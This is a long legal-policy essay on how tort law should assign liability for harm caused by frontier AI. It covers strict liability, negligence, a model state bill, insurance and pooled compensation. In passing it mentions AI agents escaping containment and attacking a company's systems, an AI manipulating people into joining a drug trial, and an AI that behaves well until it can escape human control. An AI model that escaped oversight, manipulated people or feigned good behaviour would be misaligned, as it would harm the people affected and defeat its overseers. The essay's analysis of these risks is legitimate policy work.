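A developer's internal use of its AI systems looks like the best candidate for strict liability. The developer carries on the activity itself, and few organisations test agents that can break into well-defended systems. Some evidence also suggests that the risk is hard to remove. LawAI reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed, within a few weeks, serious failures to contain AI agents.

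Frequent failures do not prove that reasonable care would have been inadequate, however. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the OpenAI breaches "a perfect example" and adds that the company tested its model with few safeguards. The shortage of safeguards weakens the example, because negligence law can deal with the problem if ordinary safeguards would have contained the agents. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped it strictly liable, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. OpenAI's admissions about its missing safeguards therefore support a negligence claim but make it harder to argue that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

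The requirement of physical harm is another obstacle. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, and that financial loss and data theft fit poorly, though he thinks courts could extend the doctrine to cover them. If $30 million of the outside firm's $40 million loss were lost sales, the firm could not recover that money under strict liability in its usual form, just as it could not under negligence. An agent that disabled a hospital's equipment would make a much better test case.

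Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities may not cover the release of an AI system. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them, according to Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Restatement gives the example of guns, where the danger comes from improper use and not from the sale. Notes to the Illinois Courts' jury instructions cite a 1989 decision that manufacturing PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, was not abnormally dangerous.

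A developer that runs a model on its own servers both sells the model and operates it each time a customer makes a request. A developer that publishes the weights looks much more like a gun maker. Courts that followed these precedents might therefore find it easier to impose strict liability on developers that host their models, even though hosting gives them more control and publishing the weights may well be riskier.

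### Judging care in a new field

Weil nonetheless thinks courts can and should apply strict liability to frontier AI. In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares creating a powerful system that nobody fully understands to blasting or keeping a pet tiger. He argues in part that courts in negligence cases judge developers against established precautions, which in AI may not be good enough.

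Weil gives the example of a developer that does all the standard testing before releasing a model. A user then bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge scam. Weil expects the developer to escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Under strict liability, the developer would have to decide for itself whether the standard precautions were enough, and it knows more about its models than a judge or regulator does.

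Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge a developer by its policies, its release decisions and its models' accident record, just as they judge careless drivers without understanding the neuroscience of attention. For cases where proof is still difficult, he proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort for a person, the jury could infer, without further evidence, that the developer had been careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken care. In the worked case, the break-in alone would be enough for the firm's claim to reach a jury, but a developer that had taken the precaution could still win.

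This would remove much of the difficulty of proof, though a jury might still accept an industry standard that was too low. *The T. J. Hooper*, the tugboat case, allows courts to reject an inadequate custom but doesn't establish what the right standard is. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, considers it premature to rely on existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming. That is a better objection to negligence than to strict liability, which can work without a settled norm of care.

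The argument from novelty will weaken with time, and the doctrine will fit less well. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, and under the third Restatement a common activity cannot count as abnormally dangerous. He cites a prediction by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that open-source models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half of April 2026. Weil qualifies the claim that frontier training is uncommon with the words "at least with current technology".

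One possible answer is for courts to ignore whether an activity is common. The economist Steven Shavell argues for this in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), and traces the requirement to the first Restatement, whose drafters seem to have invented it. A dangerous activity doesn't become safer because more people take it up, and the total harm may well grow. But trial judges have to follow their state's precedents, so Shavell's argument is likely to be more useful to legislators.

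### Deciding whether to go ahead at all

Weil also argues that courts applying negligence law do not examine the decision to engage in a risky activity. If he hits someone with his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He expects courts to treat developers the same way, examining how they tested and released a model but not whether they should have built it. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour that science cannot yet predict or prevent. In those cases, a court could not identify a precaution that the developer had failed to take.

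Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket where it creates a substantial risk to others. Courts do not treat ordinary driving as negligent because society accepts its risks, and Ramakrishnan sees no comparable acceptance of releasing a dangerous AI system. He found no AI developer that had defended a suit over dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Those sued had all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

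He is persuasive about a single major decision, such as releasing a model known to be dangerous. Weil's point is stronger for a developer that runs hundreds of tests, each with good safeguards and a small remaining risk. A jury is unlikely to decide that 300 tests were reasonable and the next hundred were not. Strict liability would add the remaining risk to the cost of every test, which would give the developer a reason to drop the least valuable ones.

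Strict liability could also discourage releases that do more good than harm. Suppose a developer could publish a model that finds flaws in software. Criminals would use it to cause $50 million of damage, while defenders would use it to prevent $200 million. Society would gain a net $150 million, but the developer could owe $50 million, with no reduction for the damage prevented. Ramakrishnan thinks such releases may become more common as dangerous capabilities spread and defenders need the same tools as attackers. Under negligence, the developer could argue that the benefits made the release reasonable.

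### Paying for the risks a company creates

Weil's most general argument is that a company takes too many risks when other people bear the losses. He doubts that strict liability would slow useful innovation much unless developers' expected liability came close to the benefits of their systems. At that point, he argues, society should want them to be cautious.

This works only if developers receive most of the benefits, because a company compares its liability with its own revenue rather than with the gain to society. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes companies pay for all the harm they cause when they receive only part of the benefit. He gives the example of a user asking about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse more often than it should, and people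 who needed the answer would not get it. He thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market in much the same way.

Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit other people. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change what the model refuses to do. A developer with a large grant would still save money by blocking questions about medicine. Only a subsidy tied to particular answers would help, and he doubts that any government could run one.

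This objection seems strong for general-purpose models that millions of people use, but weaker for internal testing, where no customer loses a useful answer. It still has some force there, because some tests produce safety knowledge that helps everyone. Weil himself acknowledges that developers will underinvest in safety research even if they have to pay for the harm they cause.

A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan accepts that this would be less harmful than a general rule but finds the boundary hard to draw. An agent's ability to attack a power grid on its own might count, but the ability to find flaws in code, whether complicated or simple, is a less clear case. He argues that courts would have to decide which capabilities count by weighing risks and benefits, as they already do in negligence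 cases.

Ramakrishnan deliberately says little about fairness between the two parties. The outside firm in the worked case did not agree to the test or share in its rewards. Some people will think the developer should pay for that reason alone, even if both rules produced the same number of accidents.

### The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill

A state legislature could settle the doctrinal disputes by declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute published a model bill to do this, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* by Alex Tsalidis, on 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill covers only very large losses and is separate from the institute's product-liability bill.

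The bill applies to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations), though states could choose another figure. A covered model must be able to work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and to cause a catastrophe. Because the computing threshold applies to the developer, a company that had once crossed it could also be liable for a smaller model. The Future of Life Institute's summary instead describes the threshold as a limit on models.

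Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure or of other assets vital to the state;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so a hundred separate deaths linked to chatbots could qualify if the claimants proved causation in each. The worked case would fall far short, and the Hugging Face incident would too, based on what is publicly known. Developers are least likely to be able to pay for the largest losses.

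Once harm reaches the threshold, the developer is liable without proof of fault. It cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that the model had intentions of its own. It can still deny that its model caused the harm. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim can recover full damages from any of them, and the developers can divide the cost according to how much each contributed.

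The clause on open-weight models covers "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. The institute presents this as an added responsibility, but the bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm and has no foreseeability test or five-year limit. A developer that published its weights could therefore argue that the clause gives it a more lenient rule. Tsalidis could prevent this argument by stating that the clause does not limit the general rule.

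The bill exempts deployers, users, cloud providers and universities from liability unless they are developers or under common control with one. Other laws would still apply to them. The bill also excludes passive investors and board members without day-to-day managerial authority. However, it defines a developer to include "any person" who controls one through day-to-day authority over training or release. Read literally, that could make a chief executive personally liable for the whole loss.

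Victims could sue individually or as a class. The state's attorney general could seek injunctions and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for harm to critical infrastructure. Contracts could not force victims into arbitration, limit the developer's liability or make a customer reimburse the developer. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury.

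The bill's remedies need redrafting. The bill lets any person "suffering catastrophic harm" sue, but one bereaved family has suffered one death, not 100. A court would probably let the family sue for its share, but the legislature could easily make that right explicit. The bill also leaves unclear what counts as a violation, because it makes developers pay for catastrophes but doesn't require them to do anything beforehand.

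### How liability affects what developers find out

The institute argues for strict liability partly because claimants cannot get at the evidence of negligence inside developers' labs. But Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks applies to strict liability as well as negligence. A company's findings about a risk can help a claimant prove that its model caused the harm. They can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Drug makers and car makers have the same reason to avoid investigating and disclosing risks, but their regulators can require tests and reports.

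The best reply in defense of strict liability is that a developer would not save money by remaining ignorant of a danger. Suppose a $200,000 study would reveal the danger in the worked case and the precaution against it. The study and the precaution together cost $1.2 million and avoid $3.6 million in expected damages. Under negligence, a developer that skipped the study might pay nothing if the jury decided that a reasonable company would have skipped it too. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the accident anyway, so it would have a strong financial reason to do the study.

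Ramakrishnan answers that juries would still award punitive damages, and perhaps more for pain and suffering, against a company that knew of a risk. These awards are a bigger concern for a company that finds a danger and ignores it than for one that fixes it, so they do not seem a strong reason to avoid investigating.

His argument about causation is harder to answer. Under strict liability, a claimant has to prove little more than that the developer's model did the damage. When OpenAI announced its responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. Strict liability would have removed that defence, so OpenAI would have had much more to lose by coming forward.

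The same incentive could affect how developers release their models. When a model runs on the developer's servers, logs can link it to an attack, but a published model may leave no such record. Under negligence, a jury can hold the riskier kind of release against the developer. Strict liability lacks that check, so a developer might publish a model partly because victims would find the harm harder to trace.

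Strict liability therefore seems better at making developers look for ways to prevent accidents, but worse at making them admit to accidents that have happened. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer fails to discover or disclose harm it caused. These might have to be large. If a developer that stays silent about a $40 million loss has a 50% chance of not being caught, silence cuts its expected bill to $20 million. Leaving aside damage to its reputation, the extra damages would have to be at least $40 million to remove the financial advantage of staying silent.

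### Rules that apply before harm occurs

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough. He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says those capabilities are emerging.

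Weil would still make liability the centre of AI governance. He argues that regulators do not know enough to write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. That is a good objection to a law that prescribes particular safeguards, but a weaker one to a duty to run tests, report incidents and let outsiders inspect the results. A regulator can enforce that duty without knowing which safeguards work best. A legislature could also combine the duty with strict liability. In the worked case, the developer would have to report that its agent had entered the firm's systems, and the firm could then claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless.

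## Which company pays, and what happens when it cannot

In the worked case, the developer was testing its own agent, so there is only one company to sue. Most models pass through several companies before any harm occurs, so a legislature that wants developers to be the first to pay must decide which company in the chain is liable and which developers the rule covers. A channelling rule places liability on one party in the chain, even if others contributed to the harm.

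### The developer or whoever runs the model

The usual argument for channelling liability to developers comes from the economics of accidents. Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, argued in 1970 for placing accident costs on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident for the least money. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) similarly argues that frontier developers have exclusive control over a model's design but face the least accountability.

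A developer's fix also reaches every customer at once. If 1,000 deployers each spend $50,000 looking for the same flaw, they spend $50 million in total. Most can do little about what they find because they cannot retrain the model. The developer could probably find and fix the flaw for much less.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum essay written shortly after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face incident, starts from the same principle but proposes that whoever deploys a model should answer for its actions as if the deployer had taken them itself. OpenAI would be responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic would be responsible for Claude even when running it on hardware rented from Google, but Google would be responsible for Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, if Google ran it on its own machines. Someone who ran a DeepSeek model at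 home would be responsible for that copy. The essay would extend the rule to criminal liability, which several readers thought excessive. One pointed out that a dog's owner has to pay for a bite, but nobody treats the owner as having bitten the victim.

The rule is practical because whoever runs a model can monitor it and switch it off. It also prevents a company from escaping liability by using somebody else's open-weight model. The essay gives no example of a company like the travel agency, which rents access to a model on the developer's servers. The developer does the computing, but the agency decides which tools the assistant can use, so both arguably run it.

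### Modified models, published weights and criminal users

The two rules differ most clearly when someone other than the developer has a copy of the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a copy to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness from the university. Developers facing strict liability would also find it hard to insure against everything a customer might do to a model. Courts have protected the makers of sound component parts for a similar reason.

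Making whoever runs the model pay is sensible in that case. It works less well if the university was careful and the wrong diagnosis came from a flaw in the original model that the developer could have found more cheaply than the university. The better rule for modified models is to make the company that introduced the flaw pay, even though identifying that company means more argument in court.

With open-weight models, the person running a copy may be anonymous, abroad or poor. One reader of the forum essay objected that its rule would do almost nothing about dangerous open-weight models. Another predicted that individuals would set up limited companies just to hold the liability. The rule also does not account for the developer's decision to publish the weights, which may be the last easy chance to prevent the harm.

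Tsalidis's strict-liability bill deals with this through a "chain of development", which includes the developer of the original model and any developer that substantially retrained it or released its weights. If someone distils the model, meaning they train a new model on its output, the chain also includes the original developer. A rival can distil a hosted model without permission by collecting its answers, so a developer could be liable for a model it never released or even knew about. The bill excludes contributors too remote for a reasonable jury to treat as a legal cause of the harm, but a developer would have to rely on a court to apply that exception.

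A malicious user is the obvious person to blame for a crime, but usually cannot pay for the damage if it is large. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer is easy to find and has money, but it could have prevented the theft only by making the model teach everyone less. Ramakrishnan notes that car dealers likewise have no duty to check whether their customers have driving licences. But he rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

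The case against the developer is much stronger if it hosts the model and ignored obvious signs of an attack. In that case, the developer could probably have prevented the harm more easily than anyone else, and making it pay would not require it to withhold lessons from honest students.

### Joint and several liability

When several companies contribute to one loss, liability rules determine who bears the cost if one of them can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can then seek contributions from the rest. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share.

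Suppose the travel agency's assistant does $10 million of damage to the hotel. A court finds the developer 60% responsible and the agency 40%, but the agency has only $1 million. Under joint and several liability, the hotel collects $10 million from the developer, which recovers $1 million from the agency and bears the other $9 million. Under several liability, the hotel receives $6 million from the developer and $1 million from the agency, and never recovers the remaining $3 million.

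Joint and several liability helps victims, but it can be hard on a company that played a small part. If the developer had been only 5% responsible, it would still have paid $9 million. Many American states have restricted the rule since the 1980s, partly because of results like this.

The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill would authorize joint and several liability across the whole AI supply chain. The institute's strict-liability bill would apply the rule only to frontier developers. Exempting deployers makes claims simpler, and a small deployer would not need insurance against a catastrophe under the bill. But a bank that carelessly gave an agent control of its payment systems would owe nothing under the bill, even if it was mostly at fault, though victims could still sue it for negligence. The bill lets a developer that has paid seek contributions from other developers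 but does not mention careless deployers, which gives deployers less reason to be careful.

### Contracts that move the cost downstream

A developer can undo much of a channelling rule with an indemnity, a contract term that would make the travel agency repay whatever the developer paid the hotel. The Future of Life Institute objects that developers use such terms to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model.

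An indemnity is worth only what the customer can pay. In the hotel example, the agency would owe the developer the whole $10 million instead of $4 million, but it would still have only $1 million. The clause could bankrupt the agency without helping the developer much. It would protect the developer much better if the customer were a large bank.

Indemnities can be useful. A deployer that decides how much freedom to give an agent has more reason to be careful if it has promised to pay for the consequences, and it can ask the developer for a lower price in return. But most deployers cannot judge the flaws in a model they did not train, and a developer that has passed on the cost of those flaws has less reason to fix them.

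Tsalidis's bill would cancel all such promises by customers. A narrower rule seems better. It could cancel indemnities that cover flaws in the model but allow those that cover the deployer's own decisions, such as removing a human approval step.

### Which developers the rule covers

Strict liability for every AI developer would cover students and small software companies. Legislatures therefore look for a threshold that separates dangerous developers from the rest, but every available measure misses some dangerous developers.

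| Threshold | Main advantage | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A developer can estimate it in advance | Developers that get dangerous capabilities from less computing power |
| Revenue | It is easy to check and selects companies that can pay | Well-funded laboratories with little to sell |
| Spending on training | It follows the scale of the work | Developers that copy a model cheaply |
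| Capability | It is closest to the danger itself | Developers whose models have abilities that nobody has found |

Tsalidis's bill suggests a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations for liability, ten times the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a developer has safety duties. Any fixed threshold is likely to become outdated as training methods improve. It can also miss a specialised model that designs dangerous biological agents, since such a model may take far less compute to train than a general-purpose one.

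An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, used spending to determine which developers it covered. The text that the State Senate published in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total on training such models. It exempted universities doing academic research. A company that had only distilled a leading model for $10 million would have fallen below the $100 million threshold.

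When the purpose is to pay victims, a revenue threshold has the odd effect of covering the companies most able to pay while leaving out new laboratories that have raised money but earn little. Those laboratories may take greater risks because they have less to lose.

Capability is a difficult basis for duties that apply before release. Kierans and colleagues list the criteria the European Commission can use to designate a model under the AI Act, including its autonomy, its benchmark results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. They find it unclear which combination would be enough. The problem is smaller for liability, because a court decides after the harm has happened. If a model has disabled a power grid, the claimant can easily show that it was capable of doing so. Tsalidis could therefore drop the compute threshold from her bill and rely on capability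 and the size of the harm. Developers would be somewhat less certain whether they needed to insure, but they could no longer avoid the rule by training a dangerous model with less compute.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed strict, joint and several liability for developers of AI systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means that a system can carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Generality means that it can do many kinds of work, including work it was not specifically trained for. Intelligence means that it matches human experts at what it does best. If a system was weak in one of these properties, its developer could claim a safe harbour and be liable only for fault.

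A self-driving car would normally qualify for the safe harbour because its AI is narrow. The developer of a system with all three properties could still qualify if an approved auditor or a government agency accepted its evidence that the system was safe and controllable. Aguirre proposes a graded scale for safety regulation, from no requirements to a ban, but his liability rule has a single step, from fault to strict liability.

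Aguirre's approach is attractive because a developer can reduce its liability by building a safer kind of product, for example by requiring human approval for an agent's actions or limiting the agent to one job. However, the safe harbour for narrow systems could protect an expert tool for designing pathogens, which may be more dangerous than a general office assistant. His test would need an exception for narrow systems built for dangerous fields.

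### When the loss is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and it could halve that chance by spending $2 billion. Reducing the chance by 0.5 percentage points would cut society's expected loss by $5 billion. But the developer can lose no more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $500 million, and it declines. Only a company worth more than $400 billion would save more than it spent.

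The real position is probably worse than these figures suggest. Much of a technology company's value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and a catastrophe would destroy much of that value just as victims began to claim.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, writes that when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause, they take too little care because their own losses are limited, and victims go without full compensation. To show how large the losses might be, he cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, estimated at $125 billion, would be enough to bankrupt the developer in the example.

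The problem affects the choice between strict liability and negligence. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a $1 trillion loss, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of a $5 trillion loss. Under strict liability, either accident would ruin the company, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might choose the safer one because a jury could then find that it had taken reasonable care and owed nothing. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers and compliance staff can use this to argue to its leaders that good safety practices may save it from bankruptcy.

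A negligence rule helps only up to a point. Under negligence, the developer worth $100 billion would save $1 billion, or 1% of its assets, by being careful enough to avoid all liability. That is twice what the precaution saves it under strict liability. It would therefore pay $800 million for the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability, and it would refuse to pay $2 billion under either rule.

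The same limit applies in another of Ramakrishnan's examples, in which a company with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion loss and could cut that chance to 0.1% with a $200 million safety programme. The company can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its expected loss without any safeguards is $100 million. Even complete immunity would therefore not be worth $200 million to a company that cared only about money, although Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt the programme.

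### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, as most states require drivers to. If an insurer could cover the whole $1 trillion loss, a fair premium for a 1% chance of that loss would be $10 billion. The precaution would cut the premium to $5 billion, so the developer would have good reason to spend $2 billion on it. This works only if the insurer can check that the developer has taken the precaution.

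No insurer is likely to offer $1 trillion of cover. If the developer bought $20 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, the precaution would save it $600 million instead of $500 million, and it would still decline to take it. Compulsory insurance is much better suited to losses the size of the one in the worked case. It would ensure that even a small developer could pay $40 million, and an insurer that refused to cover a reckless company would in effect keep that company out of the business.

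Insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a commercial insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy. These clauses could be especially hard on deployers, which may assume that their ordinary policies cover the AI tools they use. A rule that made whoever runs the model pay could therefore place liability on businesses that have no insurance for it.

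Weil supports compulsory insurance but says regulators would first have to estimate the largest harm a system is likely to cause. Insurers would need similar estimates to set premiums. Both estimates depend on better methods for testing what models can do.

Tsalidis's bill accidentally creates an obstacle to insurance. It cancels any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the bill, which is what liability insurers promise to do. A court might well decide that the legislature meant only contracts with customers and suppliers, but the bill should state that limit.

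### The nuclear model

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large commercial reactor must have private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a 5% surcharge if needed for claims and legal costs. No operator has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in a year. With around 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion.

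The law caps liability at that total. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but victims have no guaranteed right to it. The operators' insurance also covers suppliers and others who might be liable for the accident. It pays even if a supplier was at fault, so suppliers do not each need to buy their own cover.

The scheme gives victims a large fund without relying on one company's solvency. Copying it for AI would be hard because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers would each have to commit more than $3 billion to match the nuclear fund, and their combined commitments would cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss.

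Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability exists mainly to compensate victims, because a cap weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. In nuclear power, detailed safety regulation partly makes up for this, but he doubts that regulators could do the same for frontier AI. Kierans and colleagues see more promise in the nuclear model. They suggest that the government could certify developers that document their risks properly, and that a liability cap could persuade companies to seek certification.

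Certification might be worth having, but a liability cap seems a poor reward for it. A developer that could not pay for the harm from a catastrophe already has too little to lose from one, and a cap would leave it with even less to lose. The nuclear liability rule worth copying requires every operator to contribute after an accident at someone else's reactor.

### Making competitors share the loss

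Friedman, who was a law student when he published his proposal, would use that part without the cap. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

The scheme could change the result in the earlier example. Suppose the developer's competitors are together worth $400 billion and would have to contribute all of it after a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer would still save only $500 million by taking the $2 billion precaution, but its competitors would save $2 billion, half a percent of their combined value. They could pay the developer $1.7 billion to take the precaution, and everyone would be better off.

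Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems. He suggests an exemption from competition law so that they can do this without fear of prosecution. His argument depends on whether competitors can see enough of each other's work. Frontier developers guard their training methods closely, so a company might not learn that a rival's system is dangerous until it causes an accident.

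He would divide the bill according to each company's riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These reflect a company's size more than its caution, so two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one had spent billions on safeguards. Using audit results or a record of past incidents would give developers a better incentive to be careful, though a regulator would then have to judge how safe each one is.

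Friedman would have a developer's competitors help pay only after the developer had used up its own money. This is his main answer to the worry that developers would take more risks if their competitors had to help pay, because the developer would still lose everything. He is less sure about forcing a company into bankruptcy if it is close to an important safety breakthrough, or if a less careful company might buy its assets. In such cases, he suggests that the others could pay earlier, as a loan.

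Friedman's proposal seems the most useful of these schemes for losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Above that, the whole industry could be unable to pay the damages, and a catastrophe might also wipe out much of the competitors' value. The proposal could also ruin a careful company for another company's mistake, which is unfair even if it produces better incentives.

### Punitive damages for near misses

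Weil would instead charge companies for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that struggles to recruit volunteers honestly for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer serious side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. The system's behaviour also shows that its developer and the drug company risked something much worse, and Weil would add punitive damages for that risk.

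In the worked case, suppose the test also carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected cost of that risk is $100 million per test. Since only one test in ten leads to the smaller harm, a court would have to award ten times that amount, or $1 billion, in punitive damages each time the smaller harm occurred. That is 25 times the $40 million in compensation. Over many tests, the developer would pay the full expected cost of the catastrophe even if none happened.

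The method needs near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. This example assumes 10,000 near misses for every catastrophe. Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably fail if there were only ten. The chance of the smaller harm would then be 1 in 10,000, and the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. This is a serious weakness because the danger that worries him most is an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, and such a system might give no warning.

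Courts would also have trouble estimating the probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe was one in a million, the correct award would be $100 million instead of $1 billion, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. A fixed award would also let the developer reduce its expected punitive damages from $100 million to $10 million by cutting the chance of small intrusions from 10% to 1%, while doing nothing about the catastrophe. The court could correct this by raising the award to $10 billion, but only if it knew how the chance of small intrusions had changed.

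The US Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. Nine times $40 million is $360 million, just over a third of what Weil's method requires. The Court has sometimes allowed larger ratios. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a far greater loss.

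That case would help Weil if the potential loss in the worked example had threatened only the outside firm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm it had considered in such cases was harm to the claimant. Juries may consider the danger to other people when they decide how badly a defendant behaved, but may not punish the defendant directly for harming them. Almost all of the $10 trillion loss would have fallen on people outside the lawsuit, so the $1 billion award would probably not survive an appeal. Under state law, moreover, a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would not normally owe punitive damages.

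A legislature could avoid some of these problems by charging developers for the risk in advance. In the worked case, the developer would pay $100 million for each test, whether or not a near miss occurred. A regulator would still need to estimate the same uncertain probability, but it could do so before the test and revise the charge as evidence improved.

### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

Payment rules are of little use against some kinds of harm. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might leave courts unable to hear claims or enforce judgments. Insurance and shared liability work only if companies and courts still function. Punitive damages and advance charges can give a developer reasons to be careful, but they cannot compensate anyone for harm on that scale.

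Weil also points out that some harms have no suitable claimant even when the courts are working normally. His example is AI systems interfering in an election, where no individual voter would have a tort claim. In other cases, the link between a developer's conduct and the harm may be too indirect to support a claim. If one developer publishes research that helps its competitors catch up, the leading companies may rush their next models, but a person harmed by one of those models could not realistically sue the developer that published the research.

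Weil thinks that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve powerful AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. In the worked case, approval would help only if it came before in-house testing.

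## Duties set by statute, penalties, and shields from liability

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly require the largest developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. No American state requires frontier developers to get approval before they test or release a model.

A statute can impose four kinds of duty on a developer. It can require the developer to publish its safety plans and test results, to let an independent organisation check whether it follows those plans, to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care), and to pay compensation to the people it harms.

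A developer can publish everything, pass every audit and still cause harm it could cheaply have prevented. Suppose the developer in the worked case has published a plan under which the chief executive decides on any precaution costing more than $500,000, after reading the safety officer's advice. The chief executive reads the request and refuses it. An auditor checking the files will find that the company followed its plan. Leaving aside the compliance officer's report, the developer has met its duties to publish and be audited, but the outside firm has still lost $40 million.

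Under a duty of care, the refusal would itself be a breach, because it fails the Hand test. A regulator could act on that breach before the agent escaped. But if only the regulator can enforce the duty, any penalty goes to the state, and the outside firm still needs its own legal basis to sue.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk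 as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

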